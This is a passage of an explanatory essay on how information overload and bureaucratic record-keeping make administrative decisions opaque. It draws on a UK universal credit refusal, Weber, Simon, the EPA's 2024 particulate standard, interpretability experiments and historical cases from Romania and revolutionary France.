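# Information overload, bureaucracy and the opacity of AI-run administration

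## Bureaucracy, files and the right to a reason

A bureaucracy is an organisation, public or private, that decides cases through offices, written files, general rules and trained staff. Tax authorities, benefit agencies, immigration services and large insurers all work this way. Bureaucracies have repeatedly been early adopters of new information technology. In *Bureaucracy*, Raso and Adelmant trace this pattern from a calculating device for the 1890 United States census, through the office computing of the 1970s, to software that now calculates benefit payments and sorts visa applications. Caputo (2026) reports in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that the American federal government's inventory for 2025 lists 3,611 uses of artificial intelligence (AI), 445 of them "high-impact".

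As files, rules and software multiply, the people an administration governs can lose the ability to understand or fight its decisions, and so can the courts and legislatures that oversee it. Some of this difficulty is much older than the computer, and people disagree about how much of it automation creates.

### A refused claim

In August 2021 a British welfare adviser reported that the Department for Work and Pensions had refused universal credit, the United Kingdom's main benefit for people of working age, to a client living in a refuge. The woman had pre-settled status, a temporary residence status that the UK created for European citizens and their families after Brexit, and the department decided that this did not qualify her. Officials had not asked the questions that would have shown that she was the main carer of a child in education and that her spouse was a worker from the European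 Economic Area. According to the adviser, each of these facts gave her a right to reside.

Mears and Howes (2023) include the case in *You reap what you code*, their study of universal credit for the Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), a charity. They drew on a bank of problem cases sent in by advisers and members of the public. Mears (2024), in a shorter account with the same title, explains that they also used interviews with 28 claimants and 13 advisers and about 50 freedom of information requests. The problem cases are good evidence of how decisions go wrong, but not of how often this happens.

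A universal credit claim normally starts with an online form. The claimant enters her details, proves her identity online and books an interview with a caseworker, and the department's software later adds the wages that employers report to the tax office. Her answers and messages go into an online account with a "journal", which is her view of the file. Several advisers told Mears and Howes that this was a real improvement over paper files, since they could now look through a claim's whole history without formally requesting the data. But the department advised people to claim again after a refusal, and the new claim replaced the old journal, so the claimant could no longer open the refusal or the messages around it. The department said this was for privacy, because a household may have changed in between and a new partner should not see a former partner's information.

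The rule in this case was the habitual residence test. A claimant must have her main home in the UK, intend to stay, and have a right to reside that counts for the benefit. A person can hold several such rights at once, some of them through a relative. Some claimants are exempt, and CPAG (2026) publishes a template letter for refugees who want to invoke an exemption after the department has closed their claim.

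An official decides a claim by finding the facts and applying the rule to them, and here a refusal requires more findings than an award. Exemptions aside, a claimant needs only one qualifying right, so an official may refuse on this ground only after ruling out all of them. In the refuge case, according to the adviser, the official considered only pre-settled status.

None of this would be visible from the standard letter that Mears and Howes examined. It told claimants that they had failed the test because "you have not demonstrated a right to reside that qualifies you for universal credit". An index of residence rights followed, with a general account of how the department decides such cases and an assurance that officials would look only at the parts relevant to the claimant. The letter did not identify those parts. Nor did it set out which facts the official had found, on what evidence,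 or how the test applied to them. (Under the UK's Decisions and Appeals Regulations (2013), a claimant whose notice lacks reasons has a month to ask for them in writing.)

A claimant who disagrees must usually ask the department to look again, normally within one month. This step is called mandatory reconsideration. After it, she can appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, which is independent of the department. The woman in the refuge had asked for a reconsideration and heard nothing after six weeks.

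To check such a decision properly, each of the people involved would have to know something different at each step:

| Step | The claimant | The caseworker | A judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Which facts about her family matter in law | What the form leaves out, and what to ask next | What officials asked and how she answered |
| File | What the department holds about her, and from whom | Whether the records are complete and current | What the file contained on the day of the decision |
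| Rule | That several rights to reside exist | Which of them count, and what proves each | How the legislation and earlier rulings apply to each |
| Decision | Which rights the official considered | Whether the evidence excludes every qualifying right | Whether the findings rest on evidence and support the result |
| Letter | Which part of the index concerns her | Whether the template fits this case | Whether the notice met the legal requirements |
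| Appeal | The deadline, and what exactly to dispute | What a colleague decided earlier, and why | Her circumstances at the date of the original decision |

The claimant probably doesn't know the regulations, and the caseworker, who should, knows only what the file says about her family. A judge can consider both the regulations and the family's circumstances, but only months later, and as they stood on a fixed date in the past. In *KE (by DE) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions*, a case about a child's disability benefit, the directions required the tribunal to disregard circumstances that did not exist at the date of the original decision, and to admit later evidence only if it related to that time. It is therefore important that someone keeps the record as it stood. Mears and Howes found that when the department revised a monthly payment statement, the new version overwrote the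 old one in the claimant's account, and they warn that the department's tribunal papers may not always contain the original either.

### Weber's office and its reasons

The path from form to appeal fairly closely follows a description of bureaucracy that the German sociologist Max Weber wrote between 1910 and 1914. In his chapter *Bureaucracy* in *Economy and Society* (English translation 1968), the modern office has a fixed area of responsibility, set by law or regulation. Higher offices supervise lower ones, and a person can appeal a lower office's decision to a higher one through a regulated procedure. The work is based on written documents, "the files", which the office preserves. Officials are full-time, salaried and trained for their field, and they do not own their posts. They apply general rules that a person can learn. An agency with the power to regulate a matter must do so through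 general rules and may not issue a separate command for each individual, as a ruler does when granting favours.

This is what Weber called an ideal type, a deliberately one-sided model that researchers can compare with actual offices to see how they differ. Sager and Rosser (2021), in *Weberian Bureaucracy*, stress that Weber meant it neither as a description of any real administration nor as a recommendation. Universal credit differs from the type in a few places. Mandatory reconsideration resembles Weber's appeal within the hierarchy, but the tribunal is outside it. There is a file, as in Weber's type, but the claimant's copy could disappear.

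Later in the chapter, Weber writes that in principle "a system of rationally debatable 'reasons' stands behind every act of bureaucratic ...", which is important for anyone who wants to dispute a decision. He is discussing officials with wide discretion, whom some of his contemporaries praised as "creative" administrators, and he denies that such discretion amounts to free choice. He says the reasons take one of two forms. In the first, which he calls subsumption under norms, the official applies a general rule to the case. For example, an official refuses a benefit because the rule requires a qualifying right to reside and the claimant has none. In the second, the official weighs ends and means, as when an agency chooses where to put a road.

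Under older forms of rule, a lord granted or withheld things out of personal favour. A subject whom the lord turned down could plead again or find a better-connected friend, but had no stated reason to refute. A challenger can dispute each step of a decision by subsumption. The official may have picked the wrong rule or misread it, the facts may be false or incomplete, or the conclusion may not follow. The woman in the refuge disputed neither the rule nor her pre-settled status. Her adviser objected that the facts were incomplete, which a tribunal can test by looking at a school record and a payslip. Where the official has weighed ends and means, the challenger can argue that the road will not relieve the traffic, or that a cheaper one would.

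*Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (2025) describes the legal principle of giving reasons as an obligation to justify both the legal grounds of a decision and their connection with the relevant facts, though how far the law imposes this duty varies. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) defines administrative legitimacy itself as the state's durable claim to govern through rules and reasons. On Schmitz and Bryson's reading of Weber in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025), hierarchy, delegation and impersonal procedure let outsiders see what an organisation is doing and trace responsibility for each act through a chain of officials to someone voters elected.

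Weber's claim about debatable reasons holds only "in principle". An official can have a debatable reason and never write it down, or can write down a formula that would fit any refusal, much like the one in the residence letter. Weber also expected officials to guard their knowledge from outsiders. Reasons also do not guarantee justice. Weber thought that people without property would often get little help from formal equality before the law, and that their sense of what was right in a particular case would conflict with the dispassionate application of rules. Debatable reasons only give people a place to start an argument.

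### Overload, opacity and scrutability

Researchers have no agreed definition of information overload, as *Information Overload in Emergency Medicine Physicians* notes, but most definitions compare an amount of material with a person's capacity. *Factors Predicting Information Overload During the COVID-19 Pandemic in the Digital Age* defines it as more information in a given time than a person can process. For administration, the useful definition is more material bearing on a decision than a person can read and connect in the time available. Connecting the material matters as much as reading it, because a caseworker might read every page of a file and still miss that a child's school place gives the mother a right to reside.

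Opacity means that the people affected by a decision, or those overseeing it, cannot find out how an administration reached it. An administration can cause opacity by overloading people with information or by withholding it. The residence letter is an example of both, because it contained a long index of rights that might apply to anybody and nothing about its recipient.

The opposite quality is scrutability, Caputo's term for how easily outsiders can understand government action. Caputo distinguishes decisional scrutability, which concerns the reasons, evidence, assumptions and trade-offs behind a particular decision, from responsibility scrutability, which concerns who took it. A decision can have one without the other, as when a minister openly takes responsibility for a policy that nobody can follow, or when a calculation is clear but nobody can identify who made it. Raso and Adelmant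 describe how a universal credit journal can hold automated messages, messages from staff in service centres across the country and messages from the claimant's own caseworker. Finding the person who decided may therefore take some work even when the decision itself is plain. Caputo treats scrutability as a precondition of accountability, since nobody can properly review or sanction an act that they can neither understand nor attribute.

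Contestability is the practical ability of an affected person to challenge a decision and have it changed if it is wrong. It requires more than a formal right of appeal. In early 2026 a social security appeal in the UK took around eight months, according to Benefits and Work's *Appeal waiting times rise to eight months as backlog builds* (2026), and claimants won 60% of the hearings. That figure is not the error rate for all refusals, because it covers only people who chose to pursue an appeal to a hearing. For personal independence payment, a disability benefit, tribunal hearings overturned 3% of initial decisions, according to the *Personal Independence Payment official statistics to April 2026* (2026). The department conceded 19% of appeals against initial decisions before the hearing. Neither set of figures shows how many wrong refusals went unchallenged.

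### Legibility, or the view from the other side

Legibility is the reverse of scrutability. The political scientist James C. Scott used the term for a state's ability to read the society it governs. His essay *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010) begins with a road in Connecticut that people in Durham call the Guilford Road and people in Guilford call the Durham Road. Four neighbouring towns have Durham Roads of their own. Locals have no trouble with these names, but an ambulance dispatcher would, and on state maps the road is Route 77.

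Permanent surnames have a similar history. In Florence's 1427 census, a third of city households declared a second name, compared with a tenth in the countryside, where the state had less presence. Officials who want to tax, conscript or assist strangers need categories that work everywhere, and Scott includes delivering disability benefits among the tasks that require them. The categories leave things out, and people adapt to them. France once taxed houses by the number of their doors and windows, which was a good proxy for size. Peasants responded by building with as few openings as possible, which Scott says harmed their health for more than a century.

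Scott's "legibility" is how well officials understand the world. Caputo defines scrutability as "something like the inverse", or how well the world understands officials. (Usage varies, and Schmitz and Bryson call an organisation "legible" when outsiders can follow it.) Both legibility and scrutability were missing in the refuge case. The department had a clear category for the woman's immigration status but overlooked her position as a carer and a spouse. This failure of legibility led to the refusal, and a letter without findings then made the mistake hard to spot. Legibility and scrutability need not improve together. For example, employers can send the department wage data every month while the claimant still cannot compare this month's statement with the version it replaced.

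### What automation might change

"AI" covers machines with very different consequences for all this. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, examined 91 influential papers on AI in government and found that 31% motivated their work with a different kind of system from the one they studied, while 41% drew conclusions wider than their system supported. They propose five classes. Three broader groups are enough to begin with:

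- A rule-based system applies conditions that people have written, such as an income threshold for a benefit.
- A learned model scores cases by a rule that developers have fitted to past data, like the tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that rates a family's risk of child abuse or neglect from 1 to 20.
- An AI agent, built on a language model, carries out several steps of a task with some autonomy and access to tools, such as searching a government database and then filling in a form.

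The refused claim became hard to understand without any of the more advanced machinery. Mears and Howes stress that the cause was simple choices about templates and record-keeping, which the department could have made differently. The problem also predates software. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021) observes that administrative law itself developed to deal with opaque and complex decisions by human beings. A complaint that an automated office is opaque therefore leaves open the main question of which kinds of opacity are old, which automation inherits from the offices that adopt it, and which it adds.

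## How too much information defeats understanding

An administration can publish every document behind a decision and still leave outsiders unable to follow it, because they have limited time to read. This kind of opacity is hard to fix because the usual response to opacity is to release more information.

### Attention as the scarce resource

Herbert Simon, a professor of computer science and psychology who later won the Nobel prize in economics, argued in *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (1971) that information consumes its recipients' attention, so attention becomes scarce when information is plentiful. He compared this to a neighbour's two pet rabbits, one male and one female. Whether there are too many rabbits depends on how much lettuce there is, and lettuce soon runs short as the rabbits multiply. The blog Conversable Economist reprints the passage along with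 Simon's remark that the recipient bears most of the cost of information. Simon urged friends to work out what their newspaper cost them, including the time they spent reading it.

Public authorities rarely add up the time people spend reading their letters. Suppose a benefits agency adds a one-page standard index of rights to a letter it sends to 100,000 people. The extra page costs the agency almost nothing. If it takes ten minutes to read, the recipients together spend nearly 17,000 hours on it, which no budget records.

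Organisations can also mistake a shortage of attention for a shortage of equipment. *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (Caulfield, 2018) quotes Simon's example of a foreign ministry whose teletypes fell behind whenever world events became lively. The ministry replaced them with much faster line printers. Apparently no one asked whether the minister and other officials who read the dispatches could cope with the larger volume.

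Simon proposed that a computer system or a new office will reduce the demand on everyone else's attention only if it takes in more of the information that others used to receive than it sends out. It must, in the phrase that *Information and Attention* quotes, be a system that "listens and thinks more than it speaks". It can store material that people would otherwise have to receive, or it can filter and condense it. Simon thought designers should start with how much information a system will keep away from people, rather than the usual starting point of what information it will supply.

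Suppose ten directors are each sent 500 pages a week. A new unit reads those pages and sends each director a 20-page digest. This saves each director 480 pages of reading, but only if they had been reading the original 500. If they hadn't, the digest adds 20 pages to their reading.

The rule measures how much attention a filter saves, but a filter can save a lot of attention by dropping relevant information. The official's narrow check in the refuge case saved attention this way and missed the facts that mattered. Karl Deutsch, a political scientist who replied to Simon at the original talk, made a related objection. According to Caulfield, Deutsch thought that attention depends on memory, and that organisations need some redundancy so that a single bottleneck cannot eliminate relevant information.

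Offices mostly deal with their own shortage of attention by dividing the work. Jonaityte and Warglien, in *Attention and organizations*, describe two classic ways of doing this. Senior decisions narrow the choices that junior staff have to consider, and specialised posts limit what each person has to notice. Specialisation also affects what people see. Jonaityte and Warglien cite a 1958 study in which industrial executives saw mainly the aspects of a situation that related to their own department's tasks and goals. Dividing the work gives each official a manageable part of the file, but a person who wants to dispute the whole decision has to put the parts back together, usually alone and without the officials' training.

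### Seven hundred thousand comments

In February 2024 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lowered its main annual limit on fine particles in the air, generally those no more than 2.5 micrometres across, from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre. The agency received nearly 700,000 written comments on the proposal and heard from more than 300 people at a virtual hearing (EPA 2024). US agencies must respond to the significant comments they receive when making a rule. Levin (2025) examines the legal basis for this duty in *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments*.

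Reading 700,000 comments at one minute each would take about 11,700 hours, or almost seven years for someone who works 1,700 hours a year.

This overstates the work of understanding the comments, because many of them raised similar issues and EPA could group them. Some American agencies now have AI tools do the sorting, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*. Grouping reduces the agency's work but leaves more for the commenter. In its 158-page *Responses to Significant Comments on the 2023 Proposed Rule* (2024), EPA explains that it generally does not link its responses to particular commenters. A commenter who wants to find the response to her argument must therefore work out which group EPA put it in.

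The 158 pages are also only part of EPA's response. EPA asks readers to treat six documents together as its response: the comment document, the preamble to the final rule, the proposed rule, a 2019 scientific assessment, its 2022 supplement, and a policy assessment. The notice containing the preamble and the text of the rule fills 205 pages of the Federal Register, the US government's daily journal.

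Suppose a reader wants to know whether EPA's scientific advisers supported a stricter annual limit. Most of the advisers who reviewed a 2019 draft recommended keeping the existing limit. All the advisers who reviewed a 2021 draft wanted to lower it, though they disagreed about how far. Between the two reviews, the head of the agency re-established the committee's membership and selected seven members. A reader who finds only the earlier advice will get the answer wrong. One who finds only the later advice will think the need for a lower limit was never disputed, and one who finds both will wonder why the committee changed its mind.

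The record has kept growing since. In a March 2025 notice in EPA's *National Ambient Air Quality Standards (NAAQS) for PM*, the agency, under a new administration, announced a "path forward" on the standard to help manufacturers and small businesses. A letter published by Earthjustice, an environmental law organisation, accuses the agency of abandoning its defence of the 2024 limit.

### The arithmetic of linked documents

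Questions like the one about the advisers are much harder than they look because the answer depends on several documents together. Suppose a reader has time for a fraction *c* of a large record and picks documents at random. The chance of having read any particular document is *c*, and the chance of having read all *k* documents needed for an answer is about *c*^*k*. A reader who covers 20% of the record has a 20% chance of seeing one crucial document, but only a 0.8% chance (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) of seeing all of them if there are three.

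| Share of the record read | Chance of seeing one needed document | All of three | All of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0.8% | 0.006% |
| 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| 80% | 80% | 51% | 26% |
| 90% | 90% | 73% | 53% |

A reader who gets through 90% of the record still has only about an even chance of seeing all six documents in a linked set.

The formula also implies that if a record doubles in length while the reader's time stays the same, *c* halves, and the chance of seeing all of three given documents falls to an eighth of what it was. The accumulation of procedure that Caputo describes in American agencies is therefore more damaging than a page count would suggest.

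Adding readers helps less than one might expect. Suppose ten people each read a random 20% of the record. The chance that at least one of them has read any given document is 89%, and the chance that the group has covered all three documents is about 71%. But the chance that at least one member has read all three is still below 8%. An organisation can therefore hold all the information a decision depends on without any one person having enough of it to make the connection. Meetings and shared notes exist partly to close this gap, but outsiders don't usually attend the meetings.

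This calculation assumes random reading, but real readers follow references, search for words and ask people who know. If the first document leads the reader straight to the other two, the chance of seeing all three rises from 0.8% to about 20%. A good summary helps even more. In EPA's *Reconsideration of the National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Particulate Matter* (2024), the executive summary and its footnotes contain both pieces of advice from the committee and the change in its membership, so anyone who reads the first few pages can answer the question about the advisers. The calculation applies best to connections that nobody has marked, and it leaves out the work of connecting the documents after reading them.

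### The transparency paradox

Laws on open government often assume that an organisation becomes easier to understand as it discloses more. Stohl, Stohl and Leonardi (2016), in *Managing Opacity*, dispute this. They separate visibility, meaning that outsiders can get at information, from transparency, meaning that outsiders can follow the chain of activity and decisions that led to an outcome. They divide visibility into three attributes:

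- Availability: somebody has recorded an action and kept the record. If the minutes of a meeting leave out who objected, nobody can release that fact later.
- Approval: the organisation allows outsiders to see the record, because the law demands it, because similar organisations do it, or because its leaders think it right.
- Accessibility: outsiders know that the record exists, can find it, have the skill to interpret it and can do all this without unreasonable effort.

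An organisation can fail on any one of these. In the early 1970s the library of the London School of Economics had three separate catalogues, one of which listed books in order of arrival. The books were available, and presumably open to anyone with a reader's card, but finding one could mean reading the list from the start. American states long published public university staff salaries in binders at the statehouse, where hardly anyone would go to look. Putting the same figures online made them accessible without any change in the law.

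Stohl and colleagues argue that when all three attributes are high, more visibility can paradoxically make the path to a decision harder to follow. They draw this as a curve alongside the straight line of the conventional view. The curve is a proposal not based on measurements, and both axes run only from "low" to "high", so an agency could not use it to find the point at which it should stop publishing. Stohl and colleagues leave open how much information is too little or too much for outsiders to monitor an organisation effectively.

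They suggest that the paradox can arise in two ways. In inadvertent opacity, an organisation releases so much that the important items get lost among the rest. Recipients have limited capacity, and once they tire of messages they start to ignore the relevant ones too. In strategic opacity, an organisation that must disclose something it would prefer to hide surrounds it with other material, which complies with the rules but makes the item very hard to find. It can also brief selected audiences in advance, framing the story as it chooses, so that they feel they already know it when the full documents appear. According to Caulfield, the economist Martin Shubik, another speaker at the 1971 session, had already observed that one can easily swindle unwary shareholders by giving them financial details and footnotes they do not understand.

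The two kinds of opacity can look identical to a reader, who faces the same pile of paper either way. In the case of the air standard, some commenters complained that EPA's scientific assessment did not review the evidence transparently. EPA disagreed, replying that it had published a separate document solely to explain each phase of the process and had later added an appendix with the detailed steps. Nothing in this suggests that the agency was hiding anything. A toxicologist who doubts how EPA judged the quality of a study can look up the criteria in a table, as openness should allow, but an ordinary resident with asthma has two more documents to read. A single curve for "transparency" cannot show that the same disclosure can help one reader and burden another.

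### When people can see how a model works

The best experimental evidence for the paradox comes from a much smaller setting than a government archive. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 3,800 people recruited online to estimate apartment prices on New York's Upper West Side with help from a statistical model. The model added up values for an apartment's features, such as $350,000 for each bathroom.

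All participants saw the same apartments and the same eight facts about each one, but some were given a model that used two features and others a model that used eight. Some saw how much the model added or subtracted for each feature, while others saw only its prediction. The researchers had matched the models so that their rounded predictions agreed on the ordinary apartments.

They also included apartments that the model would badly misprice. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The model gave bathrooms a lot of weight regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced this apartment far too high. A person who noticed the odd layout could correct for the error.

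| Experiment | People | What the researchers did | Effect of visible workings on correcting large errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Used New York prices and asked people to guess the model's prediction before giving their own | Worse for the apartment with three bathrooms; no significant difference for one with two |
| 2 | 750 | Repeated this with prices scaled down to typical US levels | The same pattern |
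| 3 | 1,000 | Asked people to price every apartment before they saw any model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Used only the two-feature model, and warned half the people that a layout was unusual | Worse without the warning; no significant difference with it |

The researchers had preregistered these tests, meaning that they wrote down their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting the data. For experiment 1 they predicted that the groups would differ in how well they corrected errors, but not which would do better. For experiment 2 they predicted that visible workings would make people worse at correcting errors, and this happened on the three-bathroom apartment. In other preregistered tests, people who saw the workings of the simple model were clearly better at predicting its output, but they did not follow its advice more closely on ordinary apartments, where doing so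 would have improved their estimates.

The finding that fits the transparency paradox most directly comes from post hoc analyses, which the researchers devised after seeing results, and it therefore deserves less weight. In the first two experiments, the people who saw all the workings of the eight-feature model did worst at predicting the model's output, departed furthest from its advice and made the largest errors on ordinary apartments.

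Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute the missed errors to information overload, in which people looking at the model's numbers overlooked the strange apartment. Experiments 3 and 4 support this explanation, since the handicap disappeared when people had studied each apartment before seeing the model, and again when a red message drew attention to the layout. In the first two experiments, however, people who understood the model well had just guessed its inflated price, and that guess may have anchored their own. The effect remained when Experiment 4 removed the guessing step, which makes overload the better explanation, though nobody measured where participants were looking.

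"Overload" may still be a strong word for a display that explains just two features, and "distraction" seems closer. If so, the experiments show a slightly different problem from that of the 700,000 comments, since even a small amount of true and relevant information can draw attention away from the case itself. A caseworker who sees a claimant's file beside an explanation of the software's score could plausibly make the same mistake, but this is a guess, because the participants were members of the public pricing apartments.

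The researchers do not conclude that organisations should hide their models. They found the three-bathroom trap by looking at the visible coefficients, and it would have been harder to find in a closed model. An auditor with time to study a model's workings can use them to predict where it will fail. Someone deciding case after case may do better with a warning when a case is unusual, and with the workings available on request.

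### Letters, forms and administrative burden

Dealing with government takes attention as well as time, money and patience. In *Administrative Burden* (2018), Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan sort these costs into three kinds. Learning costs come from finding out that a programme exists, whether one qualifies and how to apply. Compliance costs come from filling in forms, collecting proof and attending interviews. Psychological costs include stigma, stress and the loss of control over one's own affairs. For the woman in the refuge, finding out about other rights to reside was a learning cost, and proving them was a compliance cost.

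In *Psychological Frictions and the Incomplete Take-Up of Social Benefits* (2015), Saurabh Bhargava and Dayanand Manoli tested how much the wording of an official letter matters. They worked with the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, on the earned income tax credit, a payment to people on low wages. Their 35,050 subjects had filed a tax return and appeared to qualify for the credit, but had not claimed it even after a first notice. The researchers sent them a second mailing and randomly varied its design.

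About 14% of people who received a dense notice similar to the original claimed the credit, compared with about 23% of those who received a simpler, less repetitive one. The amount of money at stake and the rules for claiming it were the same for both groups, so the difference came from the design of the notice. This is strong evidence that unnecessary text can cost people money they are entitled to.

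Bhargava and Manoli also found that showing the size of the possible benefit on the notice led still more people to claim. Messages intended to reduce stigma, or to correct people's fears about the effort of applying and the risk of an audit, did not raise claims. The experiment therefore does not support a general policy of telling people less, because recipients benefited when the authority told them how much they might gain, as well as when it removed repetition.

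A later set of experiments showed how far this result depends on what people must do after reading the letter. *Can Nudges Increase Take-Up of the EITC?* (Linos et al., 2022) reports six preregistered field experiments on the same tax credit with about a million low-income households in California. The researchers varied the content, design and sender of the messages, and sent some by post and some by text message. They found no evidence that any of the messages made people more likely to file a tax return or claim the credit. Bhargava and Manoli had written to people who had already filed and only had to complete a short worksheet, whereas many of the Californian households would have had to file an entire return. A clear letter can make it easier to learn about a benefit, but these households would still have had to do the work of filing.

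Amy Finkelstein and Matthew Notowidigdo separated these two costs more directly in *Take-Up and Targeting* (2019). They studied 30,000 older people in Pennsylvania who probably qualified for food assistance but did not receive it. Over nine months, 6% of those who got no special contact enrolled, compared with 11% of those who were told they were likely to qualify and 18% of those who were also offered help with the application. The offer of help added more to enrolment than the information did.

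## How earlier bureaucracies became hard to understand

A badly designed letter or form burdens the person who receives it, but whole administrations can also become hard to follow, and did long before computers. Sometimes a document replaced what neighbours knew, or several offices each held part of a case. Officials often knew more than the people who commanded them, and kept some of it secret. Procedures also piled up, including those that lawmakers had added to make decisions visible.

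### When a document replaces local knowledge

*Beware the AI bureaucrats*, by the historian Yuval Noah Harari (2024), starts with the invention of writing in Mesopotamia about 5,000 years ago. Before that, he argues, a person owned a field if his neighbours agreed that he did, which they showed by not building on it or harvesting it without his permission. They might accept his right to farm the land but not his right to sell it to a foreigner. Kings found such land hard to tax because nobody at court could remember who owned which field in hundreds of villages.

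Once officials recorded ownership on clay tablets, a person with the right tablet could win a field in court even if the neighbours had picked fruit there for years. Someone the whole village recognised as the owner could lose the field without a tablet. An owner could sell a field by handing over the tablet, without asking anybody. A distant archive might hold the records that settled a dispute.

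Harari names no particular tablet, village or lawsuit, so his account is better as a sketch of a mechanism than as a history. The shift from memory to documents was probably less complete than he suggests, because Babylonian sale contracts commonly listed witnesses, whose memories still supported the document. But wherever a court prefers the document, villagers who know the facts can no longer settle the matter among themselves, and those who cannot read depend on someone who can.

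In 1938 the Romanian government used this preference for documents against its Jewish citizens. Octavian Goga had become prime minister the previous December, although his antisemitic National Christian Party had won only 9% of the vote, and his government ruled by decree. Yad Vashem's *Roots of Romanian Antisemitism*, a chapter of the Wiesel Commission's report on the Holocaust in Romania, describes how Decree-law 169 of January 1938 worked. Local authorities published citizenship lists, and Jews then had forty days to submit their citizenship papers and specified supporting documents, however long their families had lived in the country. Anyone who missed the deadline, or whose documents the reviewers found deficient, became a "foreigner". The government could deport these people, and many also lost the right to work.

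Goga's government fell after about six weeks, but the royal dictatorship that followed kept the law. By the final count, 203,423 families had applied for review, and 73,253 of them, or 225,222 people, had lost their citizenship.

The Jewish Telegraphic Agency (JTA), a news service, reported the government's reasons in *225,222 Rumanian Jews, Citizenship Lost, Now Face Emigration, Tatarescu Hints*. Officials said that 33% of these people, which would be about 74,000, had not produced the necessary documents in time, and that another 35% had not met the requirements. One decree extended the deadline for filing proofs of citizenship but expressly excluded Jews. While the review was under way, JTA's *Lack of Fees for Citizenship Data Depriving Thousands of Rumanian Nationality* reported that most of those losing their citizenship could not afford the fees for the many documents required. An official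 table that lists a family under "not in time" does not show whether the family missed the deadline because it could not afford the fees.

The law's purpose was public, since Goga had taken office proclaiming "Romania for the Romanians!" But families could not find out whether any set of papers would satisfy the reviewers, and Yad Vashem counts this uncertainty among the effects of the measures. The procedure also split one political decision into tens of thousands of separate findings, each of which made the loss look like the applicant's fault for not producing a document.

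One man who had lost his citizenship challenged the law under an article of the constitution that forbade restricting civic and political rights because of ethnic origin or religion. JTA's *Rumanian Supreme Court Upholds Citizenship Revision Law* reports that the judges rejected his appeal and found no conflict with the guarantee of equal rights. Yet when the army mobilised in 1939, it called up Jews who had lost their citizenship along with everybody else, according to JTA's *Rumania Mobilizes Denationalized Jews* (1939).

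Even a family that passed the review gained little lasting protection. Yad Vashem's *The Exclusion of Jews from Romanian Society during the Antonescu Governments* describes a decree-law of August 1940 that separated "Romanians by blood" from people who were merely Romanian citizens, and denied Jews many of the benefits of citizenship. From then on, ancestry and religion mattered more than the papers that families had struggled to collect.

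### Files that nobody sees whole

A ruler who distrusts his officials can try to read everything himself. Philip II of Spain, who reigned from 1556 to 1598, tried to see the whole of his government this way, spending hours on official correspondence from territories in Europe, Asia and the Americas. *Imprudent King*, The Herald's review of Geoffrey Parker's biography of Philip, quotes a complaint from 1584 that the king spent so much time on petty details that he had none left for what mattered most.

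Revolutionary France divided the reading among clerks. During the Terror of 1793 and 1794, the Committee of Public Safety, a small group of politicians, effectively governed the country. Its staff of clerks grew from forty to four hundred in a year, according to Jacob Soll's review of Ben Kafka's *The Demon of Writing*. Committee member Louis Antoine de Saint-Just complained that "the demon of writing is waging war against us; we are unable to govern", a remark that the Washington Examiner's *The Write Stuff* quotes from the same book.

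Ben Kafka (2006), in *Paperwork*, follows the files through one of the committee's offices, the Prisoners Bureau, which gathered information about prisoners from all over the Republic. A copy clerk, Charles-Hippolyte Labussière, numbered and registered the documents for each case. At two o'clock every afternoon, an agent of another body, the Popular Commission, collected them for the Revolutionary Tribunal, which generally judged the prisoners within 48 hours. The agent did not count the documents or give a receipt, so the bureau could not prove what it had handed over and the commission could not tell whether any were missing.

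Labussière is said to have used this gap to save people. He hid documents in his desk, came back at one in the morning, soaked them in a bucket and squeezed the pulp into balls. At about six he took the balls to the public baths, broke them into pellets and threw them out of the window into the Seine. A crowd gathered to see the actors of the Comédie Française tried, but the actors never appeared because the tribunal did not have their papers. The Terror ended before anybody could draw up new ones.

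The story comes from accounts written at least eight years later. A footnote in an 1802 theatre history credited Labussière with saving more than two hundred people. Within months, a newspaper letter put the number at more than twelve hundred, and in 1803 Labussière himself gave it as 1,153.

According to the newspaper letter, Labussière handled 20 to 25 documents a day and joined the bureau three and a half months before the end of the Terror. If he worked every day and each document concerned one prisoner, he handled about 2,100 to 2,600 cases. Rescuing 1,153 people would have meant destroying about half of them. The commission may have been careless enough to overlook this, but it seems more likely that 1,153 is too high. The lack of surviving papers cannot settle the question, because Labussière, according to his authorised biographer, took care to remove all traces of his work.

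Even if Labussière saved far fewer, the handover shows how much could depend on a minor clerk. His supervisor, Fabien Pillet, reportedly advised him that the office could help prisoners without destroying anything. Clerks could work slowly and find pretexts for delay, which gave relatives time to bribe committee members. A prisoner awaiting trial could not have known whether the delay came from mercy, bribery or a lost page.

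People outside the prisons had similar trouble with the new government's offices. Bookforum's *Paper Chase*, another review of Kafka's book, describes how a clerk called Morizot lost his appeals, partly because documents went missing. Committee members also kept rotating, so his case was repeatedly sent elsewhere, to people who presumably had to learn it from the beginning.

In *The Trial*, the novelist Franz Kafka, who worked for an accident insurance institute in Prague, famously described what it is like to be unable to find the person or the reason behind a decision. Two men arrest Josef K. one morning, and he spends the rest of the book dealing with courts and officials without ever learning the charge. Because the novel is fiction, it is not evidence of how often real offices behaved this way.

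The politicians at the top also claimed to have been overwhelmed. Lazare Carnot, a member of the Committee of Public Safety, later recalled working so hard that he did not take time to dine with his wife, though they lived only a few blocks away. Ben Kafka notes in Cabinet magazine (2008) that Carnot was facing accusations of colluding in the Terror and was doing all he could to distance himself from Robespierre. Overwork is a convenient defence against such accusations, because it is hard to prove that an exhausted man read what he signed.

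### Masters, experts and official secrets

Weber thought lack of time was only part of a ruler's problem. Even a master with plenty of time for the files would usually be a "dilettante facing the expert", because trained officials know their field and he does not. Weber applied this to kings, elected presidents and parliaments, and to a people that can hold referendums and remove officials.

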